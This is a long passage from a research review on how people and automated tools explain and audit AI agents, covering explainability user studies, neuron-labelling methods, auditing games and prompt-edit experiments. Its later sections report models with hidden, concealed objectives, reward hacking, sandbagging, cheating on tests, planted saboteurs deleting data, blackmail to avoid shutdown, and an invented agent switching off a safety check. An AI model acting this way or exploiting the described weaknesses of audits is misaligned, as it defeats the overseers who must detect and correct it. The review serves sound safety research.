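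A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), examined what form people's own explanations take. Thirty participants watched StarCraft agents, predicted their next actions in eight rounds and explained each prediction in their own words. The 240 explanations referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the game, such as the number of barracks. References to time were the next most common, especially to what the agent would do later. For example, one participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers for attacks.

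Psychologists call this form, in which A enables B and B causes C, an opportunity chain. It appeared often enough that the researchers built it into a new method, whose explanations also include the later action that the current one makes possible. A further study with 90 participants covered a battle, a search-and-rescue task and a building task shared with a person. The new explanations gave better results than two alternatives. The original 240 explanations may overstate how naturally people talk about the future, because participants wrote each one just after predicting what would happen next. The researchers also counted the ideas in the explanations but did not count how many explanations were correct.

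Other explanations split the agent's expected reward into parts, such as 8 points from destroying enemies and −3 from damage to itself. A bar chart can show these amounts for each possible action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared such charts with saliency maps in a study of 124 people. Some saw the charts, some the maps, some both and some neither, and the researchers scored how well each person understood the way the agent worked. People who saw both did significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning that if the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise in about 1 in 200 such studies). Considered separately, the charts made a significant difference, but the evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

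### Choosing the better agent

Someone deciding which agent to use may not need to predict individual actions, but can't watch thousands of hours of rollouts either. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm for summarising an agent's policy, picks out the moments when its choice matters most. It relies on the agent's own estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward from each action a in situation s, and scores each situation as

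I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. Suppose a Pac-Man agent expects 12 points if it turns left and 2 if it turns right into a ghost. That junction scores 10. A stretch of corridor where the two estimates are 11 and 10 scores only 1, so the summary would show the junction first.

In an experiment, participants watched summaries of Pac-Man agents of differing ability and chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching clips from the start of the agent's play, which is what someone with little time would normally see. According to *Distal Explanations*, participants also preferred the HIGHLIGHTS summaries, but their confidence didn't always match how accurately they judged the agents.

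An agent that doesn't recognise a danger will give similar estimates to the safe and the dangerous action, so the algorithm will score that moment as unimportant. This matters for safety because a summary may omit the situations in which the agent is most mistaken.

Two good agents can be hard to compare because both may rate the same moments as important and make the same choices there, which makes their summaries look alike. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021; published version 2022) instead showed people situations in which the two agents would act differently. Participants identified the better agent more successfully with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

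### Naming the goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly. One hundred participants, recruited online, saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each by picking the agent's goal from a list of the four. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

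| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 36.7% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 27.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 23.9% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a description of its next action as from a video, but they named the right goal far less often with the description. The forecast received the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy. The agent that was trying to die raised that accuracy considerably. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs, and they named its goal correctly 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals,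 accuracy with the forecast averaged about 30%.

The video did best, but a video only shows more of the agent's behaviour. The study compared its results with guessing rather than with a group that received no explanation, so its results don't measure how much any method added to watching the agent play. The researchers also note that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that there were only four questions per method, and that nothing checked whether people stayed attentive throughout. Inattention can't be the only reason for the low scores, though, because the same people did much better with the videos.

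### Confidence and accuracy

The main worry about explanations is that a plausible one makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The confidence ratings in the Ms. Pac-Man study partly support this. Across the three methods other than video, people were right in 29% of the answers they were confident or very confident about and 28% of the rest, so confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. With the videos, accuracy generally rose with confidence, so people can sometimes tell when an explanation has helped them.

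Towers and colleagues say that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability to identify goals. The study can't establish this because it had no comparison group without explanations, and people might be just as overconfident after watching a few seconds of play. It does show that researchers shouldn't use people's confidence to decide which explanation works. Towers and colleagues report that Septon and colleagues, and Huber, Demmler and colleagues, also found poor performance alongside high confidence in experiments with other tasks and explanations.

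Researchers can use an empty explanation as a placebo to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) did this with 189 people, although its system was a pension calculator rather than a trained agent. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming US Social Security to receive the most money. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw an explanation that reflected how the calculator worked, one saw text with no new information, and one saw only the correct answer. Everyone then did ten cases without help.

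The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. Satisfaction would therefore have been a poor way to tell the useful explanations from the empty ones. Compared with no explanation, useful explanations led to significantly higher bonus payments for accuracy, but the difference in average error fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). The placebo made no significant difference to performance.

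Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier evidence on both sides. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did in a system that recommends healthy choices. Chromik and colleagues found that people given insufficient explanations rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it, which suggests that they had overestimated it. Liu, however, found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought a machine had produced them.

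The StarCraft study is also evidence against the general claim that explanations inflate people's confidence. Its causal explanations improved people's predictions without significantly raising their trust or their sense of understanding. Together, the experiments suggest that explanations don't always inflate confidence and satisfaction, but that neither is a reliable sign that an explanation has worked. A stronger test would use a trained agent, give some people a real explanation, others an empty one and others none, and measure both confidence and accuracy in every group.

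### Practice in 2026

Researchers still rely heavily on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) uses graphs of cause and effect to explain agents in a game. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave graphs for particular situations an average of 4.63 for helping them to understand, 4.50 for being satisfying and 4.75 for being reliable. *CausalXRL* concludes from such ratings that people found the explanations highly effective. All the averages reported for the graphs are close to multiples of one eighth, as they would be with eight participants. With so few people, one person changing a rating from 5 to 3 would lower an average by 0.25. Even with many more participants, the placebo result shows that an explanation can get high ratings without teaching people anything.

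A task with right answers is an improvement only if it tests understanding of the agent. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) approximates an agent's policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In its study, 50 participants used the tree to try to work out the action in four Ms. Pac-Man situations, then said how much they trusted the tree. The tree's questions compare unnamed features with thresholds, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so someone could answer perfectly by comparing numbers without learning anything about ghosts or dots. The correct answer was also whatever the tree chose, so a participant could be marked right even if the original agent would have acted differently.

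*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a more informative design, although it studies explanations of why a robot asks its questions rather than why it acts. The robot learns how to carry coffee by asking people which of two movements they prefer. Each participant answered questions with and without explanations, and the experimenters also varied how well the robot chose its questions. They measured both how good the learned behaviour was and how easy and understandable people found the questions, so they could detect an explanation that people like but that doesn't help the robot learn.

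Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, prefer measures that need no participants, because they consider user studies subjective and inconsistent between groups. They summarise a policy as logical rules, then calculate how well the rules match the agent's actions and how much each feature contributes. These measures can reveal rules that don't fit the agent, which a satisfied reader would miss. Experiments with people are still needed to establish whether anyone could use the rules to predict an action or notice a fault.

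### From lay participants to expert assessors

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent less than an hour on a small game. A safety assessor may have weeks, technical training and the ability to run new experiments. Experience might make explanations more useful, but the studies contain little evidence about how much. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between people's experience of StarCraft and their predictions, but participants rated that experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average, and the study used a modified version of the game. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, knowledge of AI and of the game, age, gender and education together accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and the researchers concluded that none of these traits predicted performance. Neither study included enough experts to show whether expertise helps.

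People may also get better at using explanations with practice. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether saliency maps of objects matched clips of Pac-Man and used the maps to predict Pac-Man's next action. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. Studies that ask only four questions about each method could therefore underestimate how well people would do after practice.

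The best evidence that experts can learn from an agent's internals comes from chess. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond what human players know, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. The test was demanding because the grandmasters had to find good moves, not just say whether the examples had helped. But four people are too few to show how well the method would work for others, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of position. Learning good ideas from an agent is also a different task from finding its flaws. AlphaZero's strength was a reason to take its concepts seriously, but someone assessing an agent can't assume that its habits are sound.

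Studies of lay people are more informative about mistakes that experts might share. When Ms. Pac-Man participants saw only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, but "lose a life" only 86 times, although each goal was correct in 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was doing something sensible. An assessor with the same tendency would overlook the agents that most need attention. Experts can also read too much into explanations, as researchers did when they published untested claims about saliency maps.

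An assessor's task is also harder because the Ms. Pac-Man participants knew that the right goal was one of four, while an assessor has to think of the possible goals, including some that nobody intended. Good results with a short list of goals therefore don't show that an explanation would help someone discover an unexpected one. Poor results are a reason to test the explanation on assessors before relying on it, preferably with agents whose faults the experimenters know and the assessors don't.

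## People compared with automated interpretability

Déletang and colleagues could not say how to automate their experiments, and people had to work hard to find good hypotheses. Language models can now write explanations in bulk, which reduces the work and lets an analyst cover far more cases. But the explanations are worth having only if they are accurate and a person can check and use them.

### Describe, predict, score

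Much automated explanation of a network's internals still follows the recipe that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They wanted a description of every neuron, or single unit, in the language model GPT-2. For each neuron, the more capable model GPT-4 reads passages that activate it strongly and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then gets the description and some passages, but not the neuron's real activity, and predicts how active the neuron is on each word. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

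r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where aᵢ is the real activity on word i, sᵢ is the predicted activity, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

Suppose an invented neuron responds to the word "apple" but to no other fruit, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "names of fruit":

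| Words | Real activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" in three sentences | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8 |
| "the", "walked", "bridge" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "pear", "plum" | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

The description scores 0.99 on the first six words, but 0.60 when "pear" and "plum" are included. It was already wrong before those two were added, but no one could have detected the error from the first six words alone.

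OpenAI's summary of the work reports that the recipe produced descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, a person would need 25,600 hours to do this, or about 13 years of full-time work. But most of the descriptions scored poorly, and fewer than 1% of the neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. Scores also fell sharply when the model under study was larger.

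Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write and evaluate descriptions as a human baseline. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than the human ones, and it also predicted neuron activity less well than people did. Both comparisons used a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of whether people would still do better. The score itself is weak no matter which model writes the descriptions.

### Stricter tests of the same descriptions

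In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron responds to everything that fits it and nothing else. Precision is the share of words fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating words that fit the description. In the fruit example, the neuron responds to three of the five fruit words, so precision is 0.6. Every word that activates it is a fruit, so recall is 1.

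For the 300 real descriptions, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. Within this group, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with better results on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to how passages are chosen for GPT-4's score, which uses the five that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

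A description can be accurate about activity that the model never uses, as happened with the rain probe in the orchard. To test whether the model uses a neuron's activity, an analyst can give it the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace that activity with the neuron's activity on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. When they chose neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions, the swaps on most tasks had about as much effect as swaps of randomly chosen neurons. Swaps had much more effect when they chose neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words, so choosing by description had missed better neurons.

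Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell whether "pizza and related food items" includes a tomato. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language to write explanations when the stakes are high. This would make the explanations easier to test but harder for most people to read.

### Automated explanation in 2025 and 2026

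The explanations fall short partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and then no short description could be right. Many researchers therefore apply the same method to features from sparse autoencoders, which should each stand for something simpler.

Scoring has improved as well. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a small Gemini model describe each feature in at most 20 words after seeing ten documents. The model then sorts 50 documents into bands, from those that leave the feature inactive to those that activate it most, and the score measures how well its ranking matches the true one. A description therefore has to predict weak and moderate activity as well as strong activity. The procedure still doesn't deliberately include near misses.

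*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies and proposes grades of evidence for feature labels. Hand-picked examples that activate a feature are weak evidence for its label. The evidence is moderate if the label also predicts the feature's activity on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger evidence comes from testing the label on examples that nearly fit it, and from showing that it doesn't fit similar features equally well.

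They also discuss a control in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained networks. A good average score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the features reflect anything the network has learned.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe two limits of sparse autoencoders that matter for safety assessment. First, a specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one, so the broader feature is inactive on some inputs it should respond to. A model may therefore still be representing deception when an assessor finds that a feature labelled "deception" is inactive. Second, simpler methods can do better. In one comparison of ways to steer a model towards answering in a chosen language, a direction computed from the model's raw activity scored 84.5,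 and one computed from sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the autoencoder.

Newer systems carry out whole investigations instead of only producing labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares one such system with human experts' published explanations of six circuits, and the system looks competitive. But the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and the system's language model may have seen them in training or guessed well. The results of Méloux and colleagues are another reason for caution, since a circuit can differ from the experts' and still pass the standard tests. *Pitfalls* proposes a check that doesn't require an expert explanation. If two components supposedly do the same job, swapping them should make no difference.

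None of these scores measures whether a person can use the result. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models to test how interpretable other models are, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure interpretability to people.

### Explaining how an agent changed during training

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same hypotheses with both machines and people. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal. They then used 900 recorded games from a successful run to study how the model's behaviour had changed over 25 rounds of training.

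One set of hypotheses came from summaries. A language model summarized each game and then each round of games, and a second model used the results to propose trends, such as increasing hostility to Germany. The other set came from a sparse autoencoder. Software selected features that became more or less active during training, and a language model described them and grouped related ones, such as those about Napoleon and royal titles. The autoencoder was applied to the activations of a different model, Gemma 3, as it processed the transcripts, so the features describe what the trained agent wrote, not the agent's own internal activity.

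In the automated test, three language models each judged which of two short passages came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy. In the first study with people, three developers of the Diplomacy environment judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and clear. In the second, 32 volunteers did nearly the same task as the language models.

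| Source of hypotheses | Passed the automated test | Rated helpful by experts | Rated clear by experts | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% | not tested |
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |

The experts liked the summary hypotheses best, but these did worst in both prediction tests. Shymanski and colleagues' placebo experiment showed the same gap between approval and usefulness. The tests put the summaries at some disadvantage, though, because a claim such as "proposes peace while planning an attack" covers several turns of a game, and a passage of about 200 words may not contain enough information to apply it.

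The automated test was also easier than it sounds. The researchers usually picked one passage because it displayed the behaviour and the other at random. A judge that is given the description "imperial language increases with training" can choose the passage with the royal titles, and would be right even if such language had not become more common. Passing therefore shows mainly that the description fits the feature. When Yan and colleagues drew both passages at random, the average gain for features hardly changed (7 percentage points instead of 8), which suggests that the selection may not matter much on average. But both figures are far below the gains of 34 to 53 points they list for their best groups of features.

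The volunteers got 48% right without a hypothesis, which is no better than guessing. They got 100% right with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence, and 83% with the one about imperial role play. Other hypotheses misled them, and accuracy fell to 20% with the one about foreign languages and to zero with one about fewer problems with tools. Averaged over all 18 hypotheses with equal weight, accuracy was about 48%, no better than without a hypothesis.

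The 277 answers come to about 15 per hypothesis, so the figures for single hypotheses are rough. People and language models disagreed most about the hypothesis that the agent increasingly switched to foreign languages. It improved the models' accuracy by 34 points and lowered the volunteers' by 28. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. The models worked from 50 pairs and the volunteers from five, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people and models and how much from the different passages they read.

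Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, and report a p-value of 0.006. The improvement is plausible but not yet well established. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, the reported p-value fits 20 games in each condition, and with ten it would be just above 0.05.

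The researchers made their most useful discovery by following up on the software's findings by hand. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature showed that it had started sending duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both habits. The rewarded habit had apparently spread to a similar action, although nobody tested this by retraining the agent without the message reward.

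### Auditing games

Nobody has a full list of what the Diplomacy agent learned, so we can't tell how much the two methods missed. An auditing game solves this problem by using a model with a known answer. One group trains a hidden behaviour into the model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and trained it to conceal that objective. The model pursued reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the trainers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. The tools available in the exercise included having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide as an assistant. Because there were only four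 teams, the 75% success rate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 19% to 99%).

Software can play the same game repeatedly, whereas people can't once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the game to an investigating agent built from a language model. The agent could chat with the model under investigation, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, it used those tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often. It then prompted the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

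A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main fault was fixating on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This is lower than the human teams' 75%, but well within that figure's uncertainty. Bricken and colleagues developed their agent on this same game, so 42% may overstate its ability.

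They built two other agents for narrower jobs. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of its runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to find worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts for a person to review.

*AuditBench* provides a much larger set of games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it and on invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which makes 56 models. The investigator,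 an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model that writes varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
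| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse.

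Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with one exception. In one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance had prompted the investigator to ask about policy. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

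These results seem to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning their auditing game. The way researchers planted the behaviour may partly explain the difference. The training documents in *AuditBench* imitate a method from that game, and white-box tools helped most on models trained that way. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another auditing game, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

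The investigator often had useful evidence but still reached the wrong answer. One model cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model grows more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of earlier tests described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. In two thirds of the attempts where the investigator could have let the model continue raw text, it never tried. The helper model seems to have worked so well because it tried many different openings, which the investigator neglected to do.

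### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Investigators who succeed in an auditing game won't necessarily succeed on a real model. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because researchers usually add them through narrow extra training, which changes a small, readable part of a network's internal activity. A natural disposition may be spread through the whole network. Players also know there is something to find, and it can usually be described in one sentence. In a real audit, an investigator has to decide whether a mixture of odd behaviours means anything.

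How a fault is planted makes a large difference. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A tool that looks excellent on the first kind of model may be useless on the second, and nobody knows which kind better resembles a future model whose fault was not planted.

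But planted behaviours can also be harder to find. Researchers choose rare triggers and train the models to resist questioning, and the original model's natural quirks can distract an investigator from the planted one. Many natural faults, by contrast, turn up in ordinary use. The duplicate messages in Diplomacy, for example, were easy to see, and the reward formula suggested a cause. We can therefore use these games to compare tools and investigators, but not to estimate what share of real faults an audit would catch.

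### A person and an automated auditor together

The best evidence for combining people and software comes from a blind game at Anthropic in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were harmless. The automated auditor was Anthropic's internal version of Petri, which makes up scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, with scores and a summary for each model. A researcher then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models, a job they also do in Anthropic's real audits.

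He sorted all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage the company, and each harmless model a probability below 50%. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs.

The software had nearly always judged the individual transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined those judgments. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 transcripts from a sabotaging model on a scale of 0 to 10, giving ten of them a 10 and the rest an average of 3. The overall average is 3.07, which is indistinguishable from the 3 that a harmless but erratic model might average. Someone who opens the ten highest-scoring transcripts will see the sabotage at once. The researcher did roughly this and found many of the incriminating examples by sorting for bizarre behaviour that nothing in the conversation had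 prompted.

The game was easy in some respects. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and some stated their intentions outright in their reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. But the game was unusually hard in another respect, because even the harmless versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since only one person took part, we can't tell from this game how well other auditors would do.

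### Dividing the work

The argument for automation is strongest when an investigation needs many attempts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes running the tool's public version on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, which would be tedious for a team of people to repeat for every new model. Software is also cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues put a full automated investigation of one odd response at a dollar or two, less than a few minutes of a researcher's time costs. Researchers can also compare methods through repeated trials, since an agent can start the same game 16 times without remembering the answer. But someone still has to read what the software flags, and a typical sparse autoencoder has more than 10,000 features to review.

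People mainly add judgement about which evidence matters. They can also notice things that no score measures, as with the diary entries. But people are slow and vary in skill. They also read too much into persuasive pictures, as the saliency-map papers showed. AI assistants have a related weakness, since they can adopt the justifications of the agents they are analysing. A person who sees only the assistant's summary may repeat the mistake, so it matters that the researcher in the sabotage game went back to the transcripts.

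As of 2026, the clearest advantage a person has shown over software is in recognising a few decisive cases among thousands and judging what they mean. This advantage may be temporary, because a program could easily report the worst transcripts as well as the average, and the result of the sabotage game gives developers a reason to build one. People may also be better at turning a clue into a precise hypothesis and at keeping track of a long investigation. Bricken and colleagues found that their agents lost track of what they were doing in ways a person wouldn't. *AuditBench* found that agents failed to use good clues, but no people played those games, so it can't show that people would have done better. Its investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help with their tools.

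Software is already good at generating varied tests, running them repeatedly and labelling individual transcripts. It makes sense for software to do these jobs and pass on its raw evidence along with its conclusions. People would then read the extreme cases and a random sample of the rest, and choose the experiments that could prove the favoured explanation wrong. They need the random sample because they can't find what the software failed to flag by reading only the flagged transcripts.

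Nobody has yet compared people, agents and mixed teams on the same set of models with equal time and access. This is feasible because the *AuditBench* models are public, but it would need many participants, since each person can attempt a given model only once.

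## Controlled experiments on language-model agents

When a language-model agent does something worrying that nobody trained into it on purpose, analysts have to find the cause by experiment, without anyone who already knows the answer, as there is in an auditing game. Many of these experiments use constructed scenarios, which are simulated workplaces where an agent has a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, which Anthropic made public in May 2025, an agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Lynch and colleagues tried similar scenarios on 16 leading models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that they found models attempted blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but a rate like that doesn't explain why the models did it.

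### Editing the prompt and counting

In an invented example, an agent pays a company's invoices, and a safety check holds back unusually large payments. The agent has been told to keep payments moving, and a deadline is close. In 80 of 100 runs, it switches the check off. An analyst lists four explanations and finds an edit to test each one.

| Explanation | Edit | Result if the explanation is right |
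|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its instructions and thinks it may switch the check off | State that the check must stay on | The rate falls sharply |
| It believes this is a test and no real money will move | Replace obviously made-up details with realistic ones | The rate falls |
| It pursues the task at any cost | Make all the invoices small enough to pass the check | The rate falls sharply |
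| It has a goal of its own, such as escaping oversight | Make all the invoices small enough to pass the check | The rate stays high, although the task no longer gives a reason |

The analyst makes one edit at a time, runs the agent another 100 times and compares the rates. Resampling means running a model many times from the same point, with or without an edit. That point can be the original prompt or any later moment in a transcript.

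Suppose that after the first edit the agent switches the check off in 74 of 100 runs. The rate has fallen by 6 points, but two batches of runs would differ somewhat even without an edit. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 0.059

and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, or 12 points. The edit could therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 18 points or raised it by 6. It may have done nothing or a good deal. To narrow the margin to 3 points, the analyst would need about 1,500 runs of each version.

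A small batch of responses is enough to detect a large effect. Karvonen and colleagues' automated system measures each edit over 30 responses, according to an Anthropic post about it. That was enough to detect the effect of renaming the parameters, which cut Gemma's errors from 26 to 1. But with 30 responses per version, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

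Another AI model, the judge, usually labels the runs, and its mistakes can look like an effect of the edit. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compares three versions of a simulated office with the same goal, mailbox and tools. In the first, the agent sees opened messages and a note that makes the harmful option explicit. The second removes the note, and the third also leaves the messages unopened, so the agent has to find the facts itself. A check of ten runs from each version confirmed the judge's labels in 9, 6 and 10 cases, respectively. If the judge really is less reliable on the second version, its errors could account for some of the apparent effect of removing the note.

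### Why a model warned the investors

Aditya and Gerson used a series of edits to study how Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, handled a request to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. One of the company's files showed that its main client was using the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to zero, so the model wasn't adding warnings to every email.

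They then removed the suspected reasons one by one. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. Removing legal concerns or harm to investors lowered it by about 10 points each, and removing harm to the company made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it caused a notable drop in warnings once several other reasons were removed. Those stronger reasons were enough to trigger a warning by themselves, so they hid the country's weaker effect. An analyst who tested each factor separately would have wrongly ruled out the country.

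Kimi's disclosure rate also varied with the recipient. It disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If only ethics had influenced the model, it should have disclosed the problem to the regulator at least as often as to the board. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake influenced the model. That is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose and what a reader would expect it to contain.

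*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists such side effects among three common problems with edits. The other two are interactions between factors, as with Sweden, and incomplete removal, where traces of a factor remain elsewhere in the prompt. Incomplete removal can make an important factor look irrelevant.

### Resampling a chain of thought

Researchers can edit the prompt to test whether the agent's circumstances matter, or edit the chain of thought to test whether a reason the model wrote down matters. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, edited chains of thought from four open models in the blackmail scenario. From each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. For each sentence, they cut off the chain of thought just before it and let the model continue from there 100 times. If the sentence matters, the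 outcomes should change when the model writes something with a different meaning instead.

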